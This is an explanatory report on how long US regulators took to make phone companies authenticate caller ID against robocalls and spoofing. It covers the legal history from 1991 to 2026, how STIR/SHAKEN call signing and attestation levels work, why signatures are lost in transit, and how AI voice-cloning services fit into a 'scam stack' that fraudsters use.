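# How long regulators take to make operators fix features that enable abuse: robocalls, caller ID spoofing and AI impersonation

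## Who carries a phone call, and why the caller's number could be false

A robocall is a call that an automatic dialler places, or one that plays an artificial or prerecorded voice to whoever answers. Caller ID spoofing means sending a false calling number, so that the receiving phone displays a bank, a hospital or a neighbour when someone else is calling. Each is sometimes lawful. Fraudsters combine them because a machine can reach millions of people cheaply and a familiar number persuades some of them to pick up. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, described a scheme in *Fake Caller ID Schemes* (2019) in which callers displayed the tax authority's number and demanded unpaid taxes. Taxpayers reported such calls to the authority more than 2.4 million times between October 2013 and March 2019, and over 15,000 of them reported losing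 about $75 million in total.

The phone companies carried those calls for others, over a network that let the caller choose what number the other person saw. An operator, such as a phone company, runs a service that others use and has the power to change it. An abuse-enabling feature is a property of such a service that wrongdoers exploit and that the operator could remove or restrict, such as unchecked caller ID. The term is not an accusation, since the operator may dislike the abuse and the feature may have many honest users.

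AI providers and online platforms are operators in the same sense. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America, an association of non-profit consumer groups, listed them beside the phone companies in testimony to Congress. His testimony, *Stopping Illegal Robocalls and Robotexts* (Winters, 2025), described a "scam stack" of businesses whose services fraudsters use, including data brokers, AI companies, caller ID spoofing services, mass-email platforms and payment firms. One of the AI companies sold voice cloning, which produces speech that sounds like a particular person, from $5 a month. The time it takes to compel such a company to act has two parts. The mandate lag is the time from documented harm to a binding rule that requires operators to fix the feature. The coverage lag is the time from the compliance deadline until most traffic or users have protection. The phone companies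 have a long record on both, most of it American.

### One call from end to end

The caller's own phone company, the originating provider, puts the call on the network. If it has no direct link to the company that serves the person called, it hands the call to an intermediate provider, which may hand it to another. The last company, the terminating provider, makes the phone ring. Many fraudulent calls start abroad and enter the US through a gateway provider. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone networks, defines a gateway provider in *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026) as a US-based intermediate provider that receives a call directly from a foreign provider. A company may play different roles in different calls.

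Before the phone rings, the originating provider's switch sends a short set-up message towards the destination. On the traditional network, the message travels over Signalling System 7 (SS7), which phone companies began to adopt in the early 1980s and which uses a separate channel from the voice. An optional field in the message holds the caller's number, which the terminating provider reads and passes to the phone's display. SS7 does not carry the caller's name, so the terminating provider looks up the number in a database of names, and a false number can therefore make the phone display a false name.

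Tu, Doupé and colleagues, in *Toward Authenticated Caller ID Transmission*, identified two weaknesses in this procedure. The caller's side could give any number, and a company along the route could change it. American law left both weaknesses in place. FCC rules from the mid-1990s required phone companies to pass the number along and let callers hide it by dialling *67 first, but US providers had no legal duty to make sure the number was genuine.

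Phone companies did little to check callers' numbers, though the system provided for checks. In *Can CLI be trusted?*, a 2007 paper on the British system, the Cambridge computer scientist Richard Clayton explained that the phone company's switch filled in the number on an ordinary home line, but a business with its own switchboard could supply one. The international standard told the phone company to validate that number unless the two had a "special arrangement", under which the customer only had to promise to use numbers properly. The message that set up the call had two bits to record whether the number came from the network or the user and, if from the user, whether it had passed a check, failed one or not been checked. The person called saw only a number or the word "withheld" or "unavailable".

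Special arrangements existed because a large firm might collect outgoing calls from dozens of sites on its own lines and deliver them to the public network wherever that was cheapest. Checking the callers' numbers would have required almost every switch in the country to compare every number with a remote database, which Clayton thought impracticable at the time. Phone companies therefore accepted the numbers that switchboards sent, so anyone who could reprogram a switchboard could send a false one.

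In the old network, carriers trusted one another to report callers' numbers accurately. According to Peterson, Schulzrinne and Tschofenig (2014), in *Secure Telephone Identity Problem Statement and Requirements*, this worked as long as the companies were few, easy to identify and within reach of the law. Cost also kept most people from exploiting that trust because, as Tu and colleagues point out, individuals and small businesses could not afford access to an SS7 switch.

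### Cheap calls and thousands of new companies

Voice over internet protocol (VoIP), which carries speech as data over an internet connection, removed the barrier of cost. A dialling program with a long list of numbers could now place millions of calls in a short time from anywhere in the world. Faking the caller's number had once required an expensive physical device on the premises. By the time of the GAO report, free software let an ordinary computer show one false number or a constantly changing set.

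Callers who did not want to run spoofing software could pay a company to spoof a number for them. In September 2004 a company called Star38 announced such a service for police, debt collectors and private investigators. It withdrew the service within days, after its founder complained of harassment and a death threat, but others went on selling the same kind of service. By 2011 shops were selling prepaid cards for spoofed calls. The FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2011) describes how such a service worked. The customer rang the company and entered a personal code, the number to display and the number to call. The company then placed the call with the chosen number as the caller ID.

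VoIP also allowed thousands of small firms to become phone companies, some of them outside the country whose numbers they used. Peterson and colleagues observed that such a firm could appear as another company's customer at one moment and as an originating or transit provider the next, and that a small subset ignored or willingly assisted abuse of their services. The old signalling stayed in place so that new equipment could work with old, and it still assumed the same trust.

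The same growth made callers harder to find. A company in the middle of the route knows which company handed it the call, and usually little more. An investigator has to trace the call back one company at a time, matching the destination number and time in each company's records. Clayton noted that if the call came in from the internet, the gateway might have only an internet address, though a payment for the service could still lead to a name.

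### The caller, the operators and the person called

An abusive call involves the caller, the operators who carry it and the person who answers. The caller is a customer of the originating provider, and the person called is a customer of the terminating provider, which often has no dealings with the caller. The company whose customer is harmed is therefore poorly placed to know who made the call.

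This shaped the industry's defence. The Alliance for Telecommunications Industry Solutions (ATIS), a standards body for phone and internet companies, stated in *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2009* (2011) that providers "cannot independently verify" calling numbers. Its explanation covers only the companies that deliver a call or pass it on. An originating provider can question its customer, and some already did. Clayton reported in 2007 that reputable VoIP providers in Britain asked for a faxed phone bill before they let a customer display a number. A phone bill is easy to forge, as he noted, but a weak check at the start of the call was possible years before any American rule required one.

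### What the law forbids, and who enforces it

Plenty of spoofing is harmless. A business may show its main number instead of an employee's line, a doctor calling patients from a personal mobile may show the surgery's number, and a call centre may show the number of the company it works for. A domestic violence shelter may need to hide its real number from an abuser but still display some number, because many phones refuse calls without one.

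American law therefore draws the line at the caller's purpose. Three statutes matter most:

- The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (1991) restricts calls that use an automatic dialler or an artificial or prerecorded voice without the consent of the person called.
- The Truth in Caller ID Act, which the president signed on 22 December 2010, forbids anyone to send misleading caller ID knowingly "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value".
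- The TRACED Act (December 2019) told the FCC to make providers authenticate caller ID. As the FCC's *Robocalls and Transmission of Misleading or Inaccurate Caller Identification Information* (2025) explains, it also gave the agency four years to bring a spoofing case, up from two, and let it propose fines for illegal robocalls without a prior warning.

The FCC writes the rules under these statutes and proposes fines. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business conduct and keeps the national Do Not Call Registry. The Justice Department prosecutes fraud and takes over when someone doesn't pay an FCC fine. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, can sue in federal court under the Truth in Caller ID Act on behalf of their residents.

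A rule that depends on the caller's purpose is hard for even a well-meaning operator to apply. The operator can find out whether a customer has a right to a number, but not what the customer intends to do with the call. In 2011 TelTech, which sold spoofing services, reminded the FCC that displaying a number without permission was not in itself illegal.

### Why regulators went after callers first

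The Truth in Caller ID Act targeted people who falsify caller ID with bad intent, and so did the rules the FCC wrote under it in June 2011. ATIS and several phone companies asked for an express exemption for carriers that pass on false numbers they receive. The FCC thought this unnecessary, since a carrier with no intent to defraud broke no rule. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer group, wanted spoofing services to be liable for transmitting false numbers on behalf of wrongdoers. The FCC refused because it read the Act as requiring the same person to have both the knowledge and the bad intent. An operator could therefore break the law only by being a party to the scheme.

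The Justice Department had made a more practical proposal, that a spoofing service should make a good-faith effort to confirm that the customer had authority to use the number, for instance by calling it once. The services replied that criminals would buy the software instead, and that a check could not reveal intent. The National Network to End Domestic Violence also objected, on behalf of shelters. In response, the department suggested that the services keep a pool of spare numbers for shelters. The group answered that abusers would learn to recognise these numbers, a serious matter for a woman under court order to call her abuser about custody.

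The shelter argument is a good one for shelters, but it does little for other lawful users, such as a doctor's surgery, which can answer a verification call. The FCC agreed that the check would not stop sophisticated criminals with their own software, but wrote that the requirement would likely reduce criminal use of spoofing. It still declined to impose one "at this time" because Congress had put no such duty on the spoofing services, although nobody had shown that the check could not be done.

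Operators also had a legal reason to let suspicious calls through, because FCC rules obliged them to complete calls. In November 2017 the FCC authorised providers to block certain robocalls without breaching those rules. The law firm Kelley Drye noted in *FCC Permits Limited Blocking to Curb Unlawful Robocalls* that the agency had never before authorised call blocking of any kind. The order covered calls from plainly invalid numbers, such as those with a nonexistent area code. Blocking was optional, and carriers remained responsible for any lawful call they stopped by mistake.

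Enforcement against callers was slow. The FCC, the FTC and the Justice Department gave GAO a list of 62 enforcement cases involving spoofed or blocked caller ID between April 2006 and June 2019, and only six of them were the FCC's. Private firms estimated that there were between 26 billion and 48 billion robocalls in 2018 alone. The comparison is rough, since many robocalls are lawful and the Justice Department's list was incomplete, but correcting for this would not close the gap. Peterson and colleagues had argued in 2014 that another prohibition was unlikely to deter people who spoof numbers to commit fraud, because they are already breaking the law. The spoofing ban also did not reach callers outside the United States until February 2020, and FCC officials told GAO that they were less likely to bring a case when the calls came wholly from abroad.

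A gateway provider, by contrast, has an American address. In January 2020 the Department of Justice brought two civil suits against US-based VoIP companies, alleging that they had knowingly served as gateway carriers for foreign fraudsters. Federal courts barred the defendants from carrying robocalls to American consumers. The department reported a sharp fall in robocalls over the following months, but the suits were only part of the cause, because the first pandemic lockdowns also shut offices and call centres in many countries during that time. The FTC obtained $1.95 million from Globex Telecom and a related firm, and a requirement that they screen their clients, in the first federal consumer protection action against a VoIP provider for assisting an illegal robocall scheme.

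An originating provider must now know its customers and take effective measures to keep illegal calls off its network. Every provider must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies sending it calls are not passing on large volumes of illegal traffic. In May 2026 the FCC proposed to make this last duty more specific. Transaction Network Services, which works on call authentication, had warned the agency that bad actors look for the entry points with the weakest protections.

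## The dates from 1991 to 2026, and where the time went

Congress restricted robocalls in 1991 and banned malicious spoofing in 2010, but the FCC did not order phone companies to authenticate callers' numbers until March 2020. About 70% of the time between the ban and the order passed before the FCC opened a proceeding on authentication. It then wrote the rule at a fairly ordinary pace for a US agency. Since the order, the delays have come from later deadlines for some providers, old equipment, and the wait between an FCC vote and the day a rule takes effect.

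In 2020 the FCC ordered providers to use STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for digitally signing the caller ID of internet-protocol calls so that later providers can check it. The FCC also keeps a register of providers, the Robocall Mitigation Database, and providers may not accept calls directly from companies not listed in it. The last column of the table counts calendar months from December 2010.

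| Date | Event | Stage | Time since December 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 1991 | President signs the Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Legal power over callers | – |
| September 2004 | Star38 announces a paid spoofing service | Early warning | – |
| 22 December 2010 | President signs the Truth in Caller ID Act | Harm documented; legal power over callers | 0 |
| June 2011 | FCC writes rules under that Act, with no duty on operators to check numbers | Legal power over callers | 6 months |
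| August 2016 | Industry's Robocall Strike Force first meets | Technical standard | 5 years 8 months |
| July 2017 | FCC opens its call authentication docket | Technical standard | 6 years 7 months |
| February 2018 | Internet engineers publish the signing standard | Technical standard | 7 years 2 months |
| 30 December 2019 | President signs the TRACED Act | Legal power over operators | 9 years |
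| 31 March 2020 | FCC orders providers to sign calls | Binding rule | 9 years 3 months |
| 30 June 2021 | Large providers must sign | Deadline | 10 years 6 months |
| 30 June 2022 | Small providers without their own network facilities must sign | Extended deadline | 11 years 6 months |
| 30 June 2023 | Small providers with their own facilities must sign | Extended deadline | 12 years 6 months |
| 30 June 2023 | Gateway providers must sign | Deadline under a later rule | 12 years 6 months |
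| 31 December 2023 | Other intermediate providers must sign | Deadline under a later rule | 13 years |
| 21 November 2024 | FCC adopts the third-party signing rule | Binding rule | 13 years 11 months |
| 30 December 2024 | FCC adopts higher fines for false database filings | Binding rule | 14 years |
| 28 April 2025 | FCC proposes a rule on non-internet networks | Proposal | 14 years 4 months |
| 18 September 2025 | Third-party signing rule takes effect | Rule in force | 14 years 9 months |
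| October 2025 | FCC proposes a rule on caller identity | Proposal | 14 years 10 months |
| 5 February 2026 | Higher database fines take effect | Rule in force | 15 years 2 months |
| April 2026 | FCC proposes a rule on customer checks | Proposal | 15 years 4 months |
| 20 May 2026 | FCC proposes a rule on upstream checks | Proposal | 15 years 5 months |
| 22 July 2026 | FCC proposes new rules for the database | Proposal | 15 years 7 months |

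### Nine years and three months to a rule

Counted from the 2010 Act, the mandate lag was nine years and three months, or 111 months. They divide as follows:

- 79 months passed before the FCC opened its docket, the numbered file in which an agency collects comments on a question.
- Another 7 passed before the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, published the standard for signing callers' numbers.
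- Another 22 passed before the TRACED Act became law.
- The FCC issued its order 3 months after that.

Some of the 79 months passed because the technology was missing, as phone companies had no common standard for signing their calls in 2011. The IETF set up a working group on the problem in 2013, and the industry's strike force, which the FCC's chairman had urged the carriers to form, took up call authentication in 2016. It is hard to say how much faster the engineers would have worked under a deadline.

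Weaker checks did not need the standard, though. The check that the Justice Department proposed for spoofing services required no cryptography, and the FCC turned it down in 2011.

In June 2019, six months before the TRACED Act, the FCC had already proposed to require signing if the large carriers did not adopt it voluntarily by the end of that year. It based its authority on the control over phone numbers that Congress had given it in 1996. Still, its narrow reading of the 2010 Act and the speed of its order, which came three months after Congress told it to act, suggest that it was waiting for a new statute. The new statute helped because the FCC might otherwise have had to defend its claim of authority in court, but the statute's main contribution was probably the deadline, which Congress set at eighteen months after enactment.

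The industry's reluctance mattered most in the 22 months between the standard and the statute. The FCC spent much of that time asking carriers to adopt signing voluntarily, and in November 2018 its chairman wrote to the largest ones to press for adoption during 2019. "Resistance" may be too strong a word, since these companies had helped to write the standard, but no rule required them to adopt it quickly.

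For most of the 79 months, the FCC had no proceeding under way that could have required operators to authenticate numbers. This was the largest single cause of delay, and it fits none of these headings. Procedure in the narrow sense, from statute to order, took three of the 111 months.

### Where the clock starts

December 2010 is a defensible starting date because by then Congress had accepted that spoofing did harm. It isn't the only one. Measured to the same order of March 2020, the mandate lag comes out as:

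- 28 years and 3 months from the signing of the 1991 Act. Trusty (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty*, dated the bill's introduction to July 1991, so Congress needed only about five months to pass it. But that Act restricted robocalls, not spoofing.
- 15 years and 6 months from September 2004, when a company first advertised spoofing to paying customers. Someone who thinks an operator should act on a foreseeable abuse would start here.
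- 6 years and 5 months from October 2013, when the count of calls impersonating the tax authority begins. This suits a reader who wants harm on a large scale, with numbers attached.
- 2 years and 1 month from February 2018, when the signing standard existed.

The answers differ by a factor of more than thirteen, and each is correct for its own question. Counting from 2018 measures how fast a regulator moves once engineers have a fix ready, but it ignores the possibility that the fix was late because nobody had demanded one. Counting from 2010 is a better measure of how long the public waited. If anything, it understates the wait, since Congress doesn't usually ban a practice before people have complained about it.

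### How the FCC compares with other agencies

Published figures on rulemaking generally count from when an agency begins work on a rule. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), GAO examined 16 rules from several agencies and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. A later GAO study, *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), found that the standards the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and the slowest took nineteen.

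The call-signing rulemaking took two years and eight months, from the opening of the docket in July 2017 to the order in March 2020, which is quicker than GAO's average of four years. The comparison is loose, because GAO's 16 rules were case studies and the workplace agency faces unusually heavy demands for evidence. Still, even a slow rulemaking would explain only part of the nine years. The FCC could have opened its docket in 2011, taken four years, and had a rule of some kind by 2015.

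The FCC took no longer to vote on its later robocall rules. It asked in March 2023 whether providers should be able to hire outside firms to sign their calls, and voted on the question twenty months later. It published its proposal for database fines on 12 September 2024 and adopted the fines 109 days later, on 30 December.

Industry objections do not seem to have delayed the vote on fines, though they may have affected the amount. According to the FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database; CORES Registration System* (2026), the state attorneys general wanted the statutory maximum for false filings. Three trade associations, NCTA, INCOMPAS and CCA, opposed any fine unless the FCC first gave the company a chance to correct the filing or found that the company had acted wilfully. The FCC set a base fine of $10,000 for each violation, which it called a middle ground,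 and $1,000 for failing to update a filing within ten business days of a change. Both fines can build up daily until the company corrects the filing.

### Deadlines that moved, and the coverage lag

The TRACED Act required providers to sign calls on the internet-protocol parts of their networks by 30 June 2021. Congress also let the FCC postpone the date for providers that would suffer undue hardship, and the agency did so in 2020. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Performs Required Evaluation of STIR/SHAKEN Implementation Extensions* (2025) sets out the sequence. Small providers, with 100,000 lines or fewer, received two more years, until 30 June 2023. In 2021 the FCC cut that extension to one year for small providers without their own network facilities, because it judged them likely sources of illegal robocalls. Two companies applied for their own extensions, and the FCC refused both.

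The FCC's 2020 orders did not strictly oblige companies in the middle of a call's route to sign calls that reached them unsigned. The agency extended the requirement to gateway providers in May 2022, with a deadline of 30 June 2023, and to other intermediate providers in March 2023, with a deadline of 31 December 2023. The first deadline, 30 June 2021, and the last are thirty months apart, partly because the FCC dealt with one kind of company at a time.

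The coverage lag has now passed five years. In its April 2025 proposal on older networks, the FCC cited a count by TransNexus, a company that tracks call signing, which found that 42.8 per cent of calls carried a signature when they arrived. The count covered the six months to January 2025, more than three and a half years after the first deadline. About half of calls still arrived unsigned in 2026. "Most traffic" is an imprecise threshold, and a share so close to half could cross it in any month, so the final lag may be only a little over five years. Measuring from the December 2023 deadline instead would halve it. The share of calls that are signed is also an imperfect measure of protection.

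One extension remains open-ended mainly because of old equipment. A call loses its signature when it crosses older, non-internet parts of the network, and Congress required the FCC to postpone the duty there until a workable method was "reasonably available". ATIS and others had already put forward specific methods when the FCC asked in May 2022 whether it should require one. The FCC proposed a requirement 35 months later, in April 2025. Technology, law and cost are hard to separate here. Methods exist, but the FCC has to find that they meet the statutory test, and somebody has to pay for them or for replacing the equipment. Rural carriers told the FCC that they supported the move to all-internet networks but should not bear a disproportionate share of the cost while larger carriers gained, according to Law360's *Rural Telecom Providers Worried Over IP Transition Costs*.

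One small extension has outlasted its main reason by five years, almost entirely because of procedure. To sign calls, a provider needs a credential called a token, and in 2020 the FCC excused companies that the industry's own rules prevented from getting one. The body that runs the system changed those rules in May 2021, which resolved the main problem before the first deadline. Staff at the FCC's Wireline Competition Bureau have reviewed the extension every year since and kept it. In December 2025 they found that 105 filings, 1.13 per cent of the database, still claimed it, many without fully explaining why, and that no provider had written in to defend it. The staff thought it might no longer be necessary but kept it, partly to finish checking the claims. Only the commissioners can repeal it, and in May 2026 they proposed to repeal extensions. By the staff's account, this one does little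 harm to the system.

### From the vote to the day a rule applies

After the commissioners vote for a rule, the agency must publish it in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and the rule normally cannot take effect until at least thirty days later. If the rule makes companies keep records or file information, the agency must also get approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules and forms. The agency normally has to invite comments for sixty days before asking OMB for approval, and OMB then has up to sixty days to decide.

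The third-party signing rule went through all of this. It lets a provider hire another firm to do the technical work of signing, as long as the provider decides how strongly to vouch for each call and uses its own certificate. The FCC adopted it on 21 November 2024, and compliance became compulsory on 18 September 2025, 301 days later. The dates in the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Effective Date for STIR/SHAKEN Rules* (2025) divide the wait into three parts:

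- 263 days from the vote until OMB approved the record-keeping and certification requirements, on 11 August 2025.
- 8 days until the *Federal Register* published the rule.
- 30 days from publication to compliance.

The paperwork review explains only part of the 263 days. The FCC had promised providers at least 210 days from the order's release, which ran to 20 June 2025 regardless of what OMB did. Review and publication added 90 days to a wait that the FCC had mostly chosen. Much of the rule needed no OMB approval, but the FCC held those parts back too because a company could hardly comply with them without also complying with the parts under review.

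The database fines took longer, 402 days from adoption to taking effect, mostly because of a delay in publication. The FCC adopted them on 30 December 2024 and released the text nine days later, but the *Federal Register* did not publish it for another 363 days, until 6 January 2026. The fines took effect on 5 February. They were not among the provisions that had to wait for OMB review, so that review does not directly explain the delay. Perhaps the agency wanted to publish the order in one piece. The wait after the vote was nearly four times as long as the 109 days between the published proposal and the vote.

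In early January 2026, several other parts of the same order, including a duty to recertify filings every year, were delayed indefinitely, according to Kelley Drye's *Important “Robocall” Regulatory Updates* (2026). The FCC soon set the first recertification deadline for 1 March 2026. The $100 filing fee still awaited notice to Congress and changes to the FCC's computer systems, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Announces March 1, 2026 Robocall Mitigation Recertification Deadline*.

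The FCC can move faster, as it did in *Numbering Policies for Modern Communications* (2026), which extended its checks on VoIP companies that obtain phone numbers directly. It adopted the rule on 18 December 2025, the *Federal Register* published it on 17 February 2026, and it took effect on 19 March, 91 days after the vote. The FCC did this by setting a separate compliance date for one paragraph so that the rest of the rule could take effect. But it had adopted the same checks for new applicants in 2023, and those took effect in August 2024. It did not extend them to companies that already had access, some of them since 2016, until the 2025 vote.

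A rule can also stall after it has begun to apply. In 2024 the FCC adopted a rule on how people withdraw their consent to robocalls. One part would require callers to treat a single refusal as covering all their later robocalls and robotexts, even on unrelated matters. The agency waived that part for a year in April 2025, said in October that it might change or drop the rule, and in January 2026 extended the waiver to 31 January 2027. The rule binds callers, not operators, but a duty on operators could be delayed in the same way.

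### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Five proposals that would put further duties on operators were pending during 2026:

- Non-internet networks: adopted on 28 April 2025.
- Caller identity: adopted in October 2025 and released on 29 October.
- Customer checks: adopted in April 2026 and released on 1 May.
- Upstream checks: adopted on 20 May 2026.
- The database: adopted on 22 July 2026.

When the commissioners "adopt" a proposal, they vote only to ask for comments on it. The comment period starts when the *Federal Register* publishes the proposal, so publication delays can slow a rule at the beginning as well as at the end. The caller identity proposal was published on 5 December 2025, 37 days after its release. Comments and replies then ran until 3 February 2026, according to tlp.law's *FCC Publishes FNPRM and Public Notice Proposing to Enhance Robocall Protections* (2025), so the agency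 did not have a complete set of responses until 97 days after release.

None of the five appears to have become a final rule by early December 2026. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), still described the proceeding on upstream checks as ongoing in late July. It counted four other robocall rulemakings opened by the FCC since late March, including one on the resale of phone numbers and one on call centres. The FCC had a further robocall item on its September agenda (Neenan, *FCC to Vote on Orders Narrowing NEPA, Opening Satellite Spectrum*, 2026). On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecoms companies from direct access to US phone numbers (Phillips, *Fed up with robocalls?*, 2026), but that vote does not seem to settle any of the five.

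The two most recent rules on signing and the database give a rough idea of what to expect. Third-party signing took 28 months from the published request for comments to the day the rule applied, and the database fines took 17. At those speeds, the proposal on non-internet networks would take effect between September 2026, which has already passed, and August 2027. The July 2026 database proposal would take effect between December 2027 and November 2028. Neither estimate includes any extra time the FCC gives companies to change their equipment, which was fifteen months for large providers in 2020.

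## How call signing works, and where the signature is lost

STIR/SHAKEN combines two sets of standards. The IETF wrote the first, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR), which defines how to attach a signed statement about the caller's number to a call. STIR allows many ways of doing this, so ATIS and the SIP Forum, an industry association, wrote a stricter version for phone companies, called SHAKEN. Together, the two sets of standards let the company that delivers a call check which other company vouched for the number, but not whether the caller is honest. On many calls, the signature is lost before it reaches the delivering company.

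### A signed call, step by step

On an internet-protocol network, a call starts with a set-up message in the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) format. This message does the job that SS7 does on the traditional network but has room for extra fields. Signing uses one of them, the identity header.

1. The originating provider considers what it knows about its customer and the customer's right to the number, and chooses an attestation level: A, B or C.
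2. It builds a token, a short block of text that holds the calling number, the number called, the time, the attestation level and a code for the source of the call.
3. It computes a digital signature over the token with a private key that only it holds.
4. It puts the signed token in the identity header, along with the internet address of its certificate, which contains the matching public key. Then it sends the call on.
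5. Any intermediate providers pass the header along.
6. The terminating provider fetches the certificate, checks that an approved authority issued it, and uses the public key to test the signature. The test fails if anyone has altered the token. The provider also checks that the token is recent and that its number matches the one in the set-up message.

The terminating provider passes the result to the software that decides whether to block the call, label it as likely spam or let it ring normally.

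Official descriptions often get the third step wrong by calling the information encrypted. In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC wrote that the originating provider encrypts the information and the terminating provider decrypts it with the public key, and its April 2025 proposal also describes the information as encrypted. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) correctly describes the token as signed, which means that anyone can read it but any change to it can be detected, whereas encryption would hide its contents. The difference matters in practice because one remedy for lost signatures stores copies of these readable tokens in shared databases.

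### Levels A, B and C

The attestation level records how much the signing provider knows. The standards set three conditions, and the level depends on how many the provider meets.

| Level | Provider put the call on the internet-protocol network | Provider has a direct relationship with its customer and can identify it | Provider has verified the customer's link to the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
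| B (partial) | Yes | Yes | No |
| C (gateway) | Not necessarily | No | No |

A phone company that assigned a dental practice its number can give the practice's calls an A. If the practice places calls through a different company, that company knows the customer but not whether the number belongs to the practice, and would normally give a B. A gateway provider gives a foreign call a C, which shows only where the call entered the American network.

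A low attestation level is not evidence of spoofing. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that its phone company planned to give its users' calls a C, and Convo feared that other companies would block them or label them as spam. The rules are also unclear about when an originating provider can give a C. The standards allow it whenever a provider can't meet the conditions for A or B, but the industry's guidance gives a C from an originating provider as an example of improper attestation.

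### Who vouches for the phone company

The terminating provider has to be able to trust the certificate behind the signature, and three kinds of body share responsibility for making that possible. The Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), a board that the phone industry organised under ATIS in 2018, sets the policy. It chooses the Policy Administrator, currently the company iconectiv, which vets phone companies and issues the credential, or token, that each one needs to sign calls. The token does not travel with calls. The Policy Administrator also approves the Certification Authorities, the firms that issue certificates to providers holding a token. Certificates expire, so a provider must present its token again to get new ones.

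More than 1,900 providers had joined the call-signing system by the end of 2025, according to STI-GA. Over 550 of them joined that year, most between June and September, as the deadline approached for every provider to sign with its own certificate. STI-GA's fees for 2026 range from $450 for the smallest providers to $97,500 for the largest. The number of Certification Authorities is less certain. STI-GA reported that one of 15 closed in 2025, but the FCC counted 11 in April 2026.

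A provider can be penalized by having its credential revoked, which stops it from renewing its certificates. For 2025, STI-GA reported 99 revocations for unpaid fees, 99 for missing revenue data, and seven that followed the loss of a database filing. Its report lists none for a false attestation.

*Spoofing Against Spoofing* (Wang, Delavar and colleagues, 2023) points to a conflict of interest. Some telecoms companies that helped write the standards later became Certification Authorities, and so collected fees from firms that the FCC had required to buy certificates. STI-GA published a conflict of interest policy in August 2025, but the policy covers ties between the Policy Administrator and the companies it approves. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the FCC asked in May 2026 whether such rules should also apply to Certification Authorities that are phone companies or have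 ties to them.

### What a valid signature proves

Wang and colleagues object to the FCC's description of STIR/SHAKEN as caller ID authentication. They argue that the cryptography authenticates the phone company, because the company alone holds the private key, while the company only asserts that the caller's number is correct. They are right, and this explains how a robocall with a cloned voice of President Biden could carry a valid signature and an A-level attestation.

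They go too far when they suggest that identifying the carrier may not have been a major problem. A signature identifies the company that vouched for the call, so an investigator may not need to trace the whole route back. ZipDX, a conferencing company, told the FCC that the originating provider had signed the call in about 65% of tracebacks. Signatures can therefore shorten many investigations, but in more than a third of tracebacks the originating provider had not signed the call.

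Accurate attestation would not stop all fraud. The National Consumer Law Center and two other groups pointed out that callers can rent phone numbers for temporary use (NCLC, 2026). A company can truthfully give an A to a customer who has rented a number, even if the customer is a fraudster. But accurate attestation would make it much harder for that fraudster to display a bank's number.

### How links lose the signature

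Older parts of the phone network carry calls by time-division multiplexing (TDM), which gives each call fixed time slots on a shared line, and usually set them up with the SS7 signaling protocol. Neither has a place for the identity header, which holds the signed token. When a provider converts an internet call to TDM for the next link, the token is lost, and converting the call back later doesn't restore it, so even a call that begins and ends on modern networks can lose its signature along the way.

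Adei and colleagues describe another cause of lost signatures, which also affects internet links. A phone company usually ends the incoming connection and starts a new one instead of forwarding the call, so that it can apply its own routing and billing, and the identity header is often lost in the process. Companies also tend to choose the cheapest route, so a caller's provider can't be sure which networks a call will cross.

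Small losses add up quickly over several links. Suppose that originating providers sign 90% of calls, that each call crosses three links, and that each link keeps the signature 85% of the time. The share that arrives signed is

0.90 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55,

or about 55%. Of every 100 calls, 45 arrive unsigned, but only 10 of those started that way. The other 35 lost their signatures on the way. If every originating provider signed every call, the share arriving signed would rise only to 61%. If each link kept 95% of signatures instead, it would rise to 77%.

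These figures are invented, and the calculation treats each link's losses as independent. Real losses are more uneven, since a TDM link without a workaround loses every signature and a well-run internet route may lose almost none. But the example shows why a large share of calls can arrive unsigned even when compliance with a rule aimed at the start of the call is high.

Some of the loss may be deliberate. TransNexus, which sells signing software, told the FCC the share of calls arriving signed had fallen from 49% to 38% in the year to September 2025, and attributed the fall partly to older links. Trade groups including ACA International, which represents debt collectors, alleged that scam calls are deliberately routed over such links. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, and a company that only wants the cheapest route can lose signatures unintentionally.

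### Attestations that providers can't support

The clearest evidence of false attestation comes from invalid numbers. No customer can have the right to use such a number, so an A on a call from one must be wrong. Transaction Network Services told the FCC that certain top-tier carriers gave an A to about 8% of their calls from invalid numbers in the first half of 2025, compared with 57% for other carriers.

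Other figures in the same FCC proposal are harder to interpret:

- Numeracle, which sells identity services to business callers, reported that 48% of illegal calls carried an A. A call can be illegal without a false number, for instance because the person called never consented to it.
- Numeracle also reported an A on 93.4% of robocall traffic from the most prolific signers of robocalls. Many robocalls are lawful, and many of the companies that make them have every right to their numbers.
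- The American Bankers Association studied 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half carried an A or a B, but a B makes no claim about the number.

Most of these groups also have a commercial interest in the rules. Still, the bankers' calls displayed numbers that didn't belong to the callers, so any A-level attestation among them was false, and the invalid-number figures suggest that the problem reaches well beyond a few rogue firms. TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy* found that five of 13 filers in an FCC review raised improper A-level attestations as a problem.

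The call-signing standards let each provider decide what counts as a legitimate right to use a number, with only a warning that its reputation may depend on how careful it is. The FCC thinks some providers have interpreted that discretion too broadly. Lingo Telecom, which signed the calls that used a clone of Biden's voice, had relied on its customer's general assurance about the numbers the customer would use.

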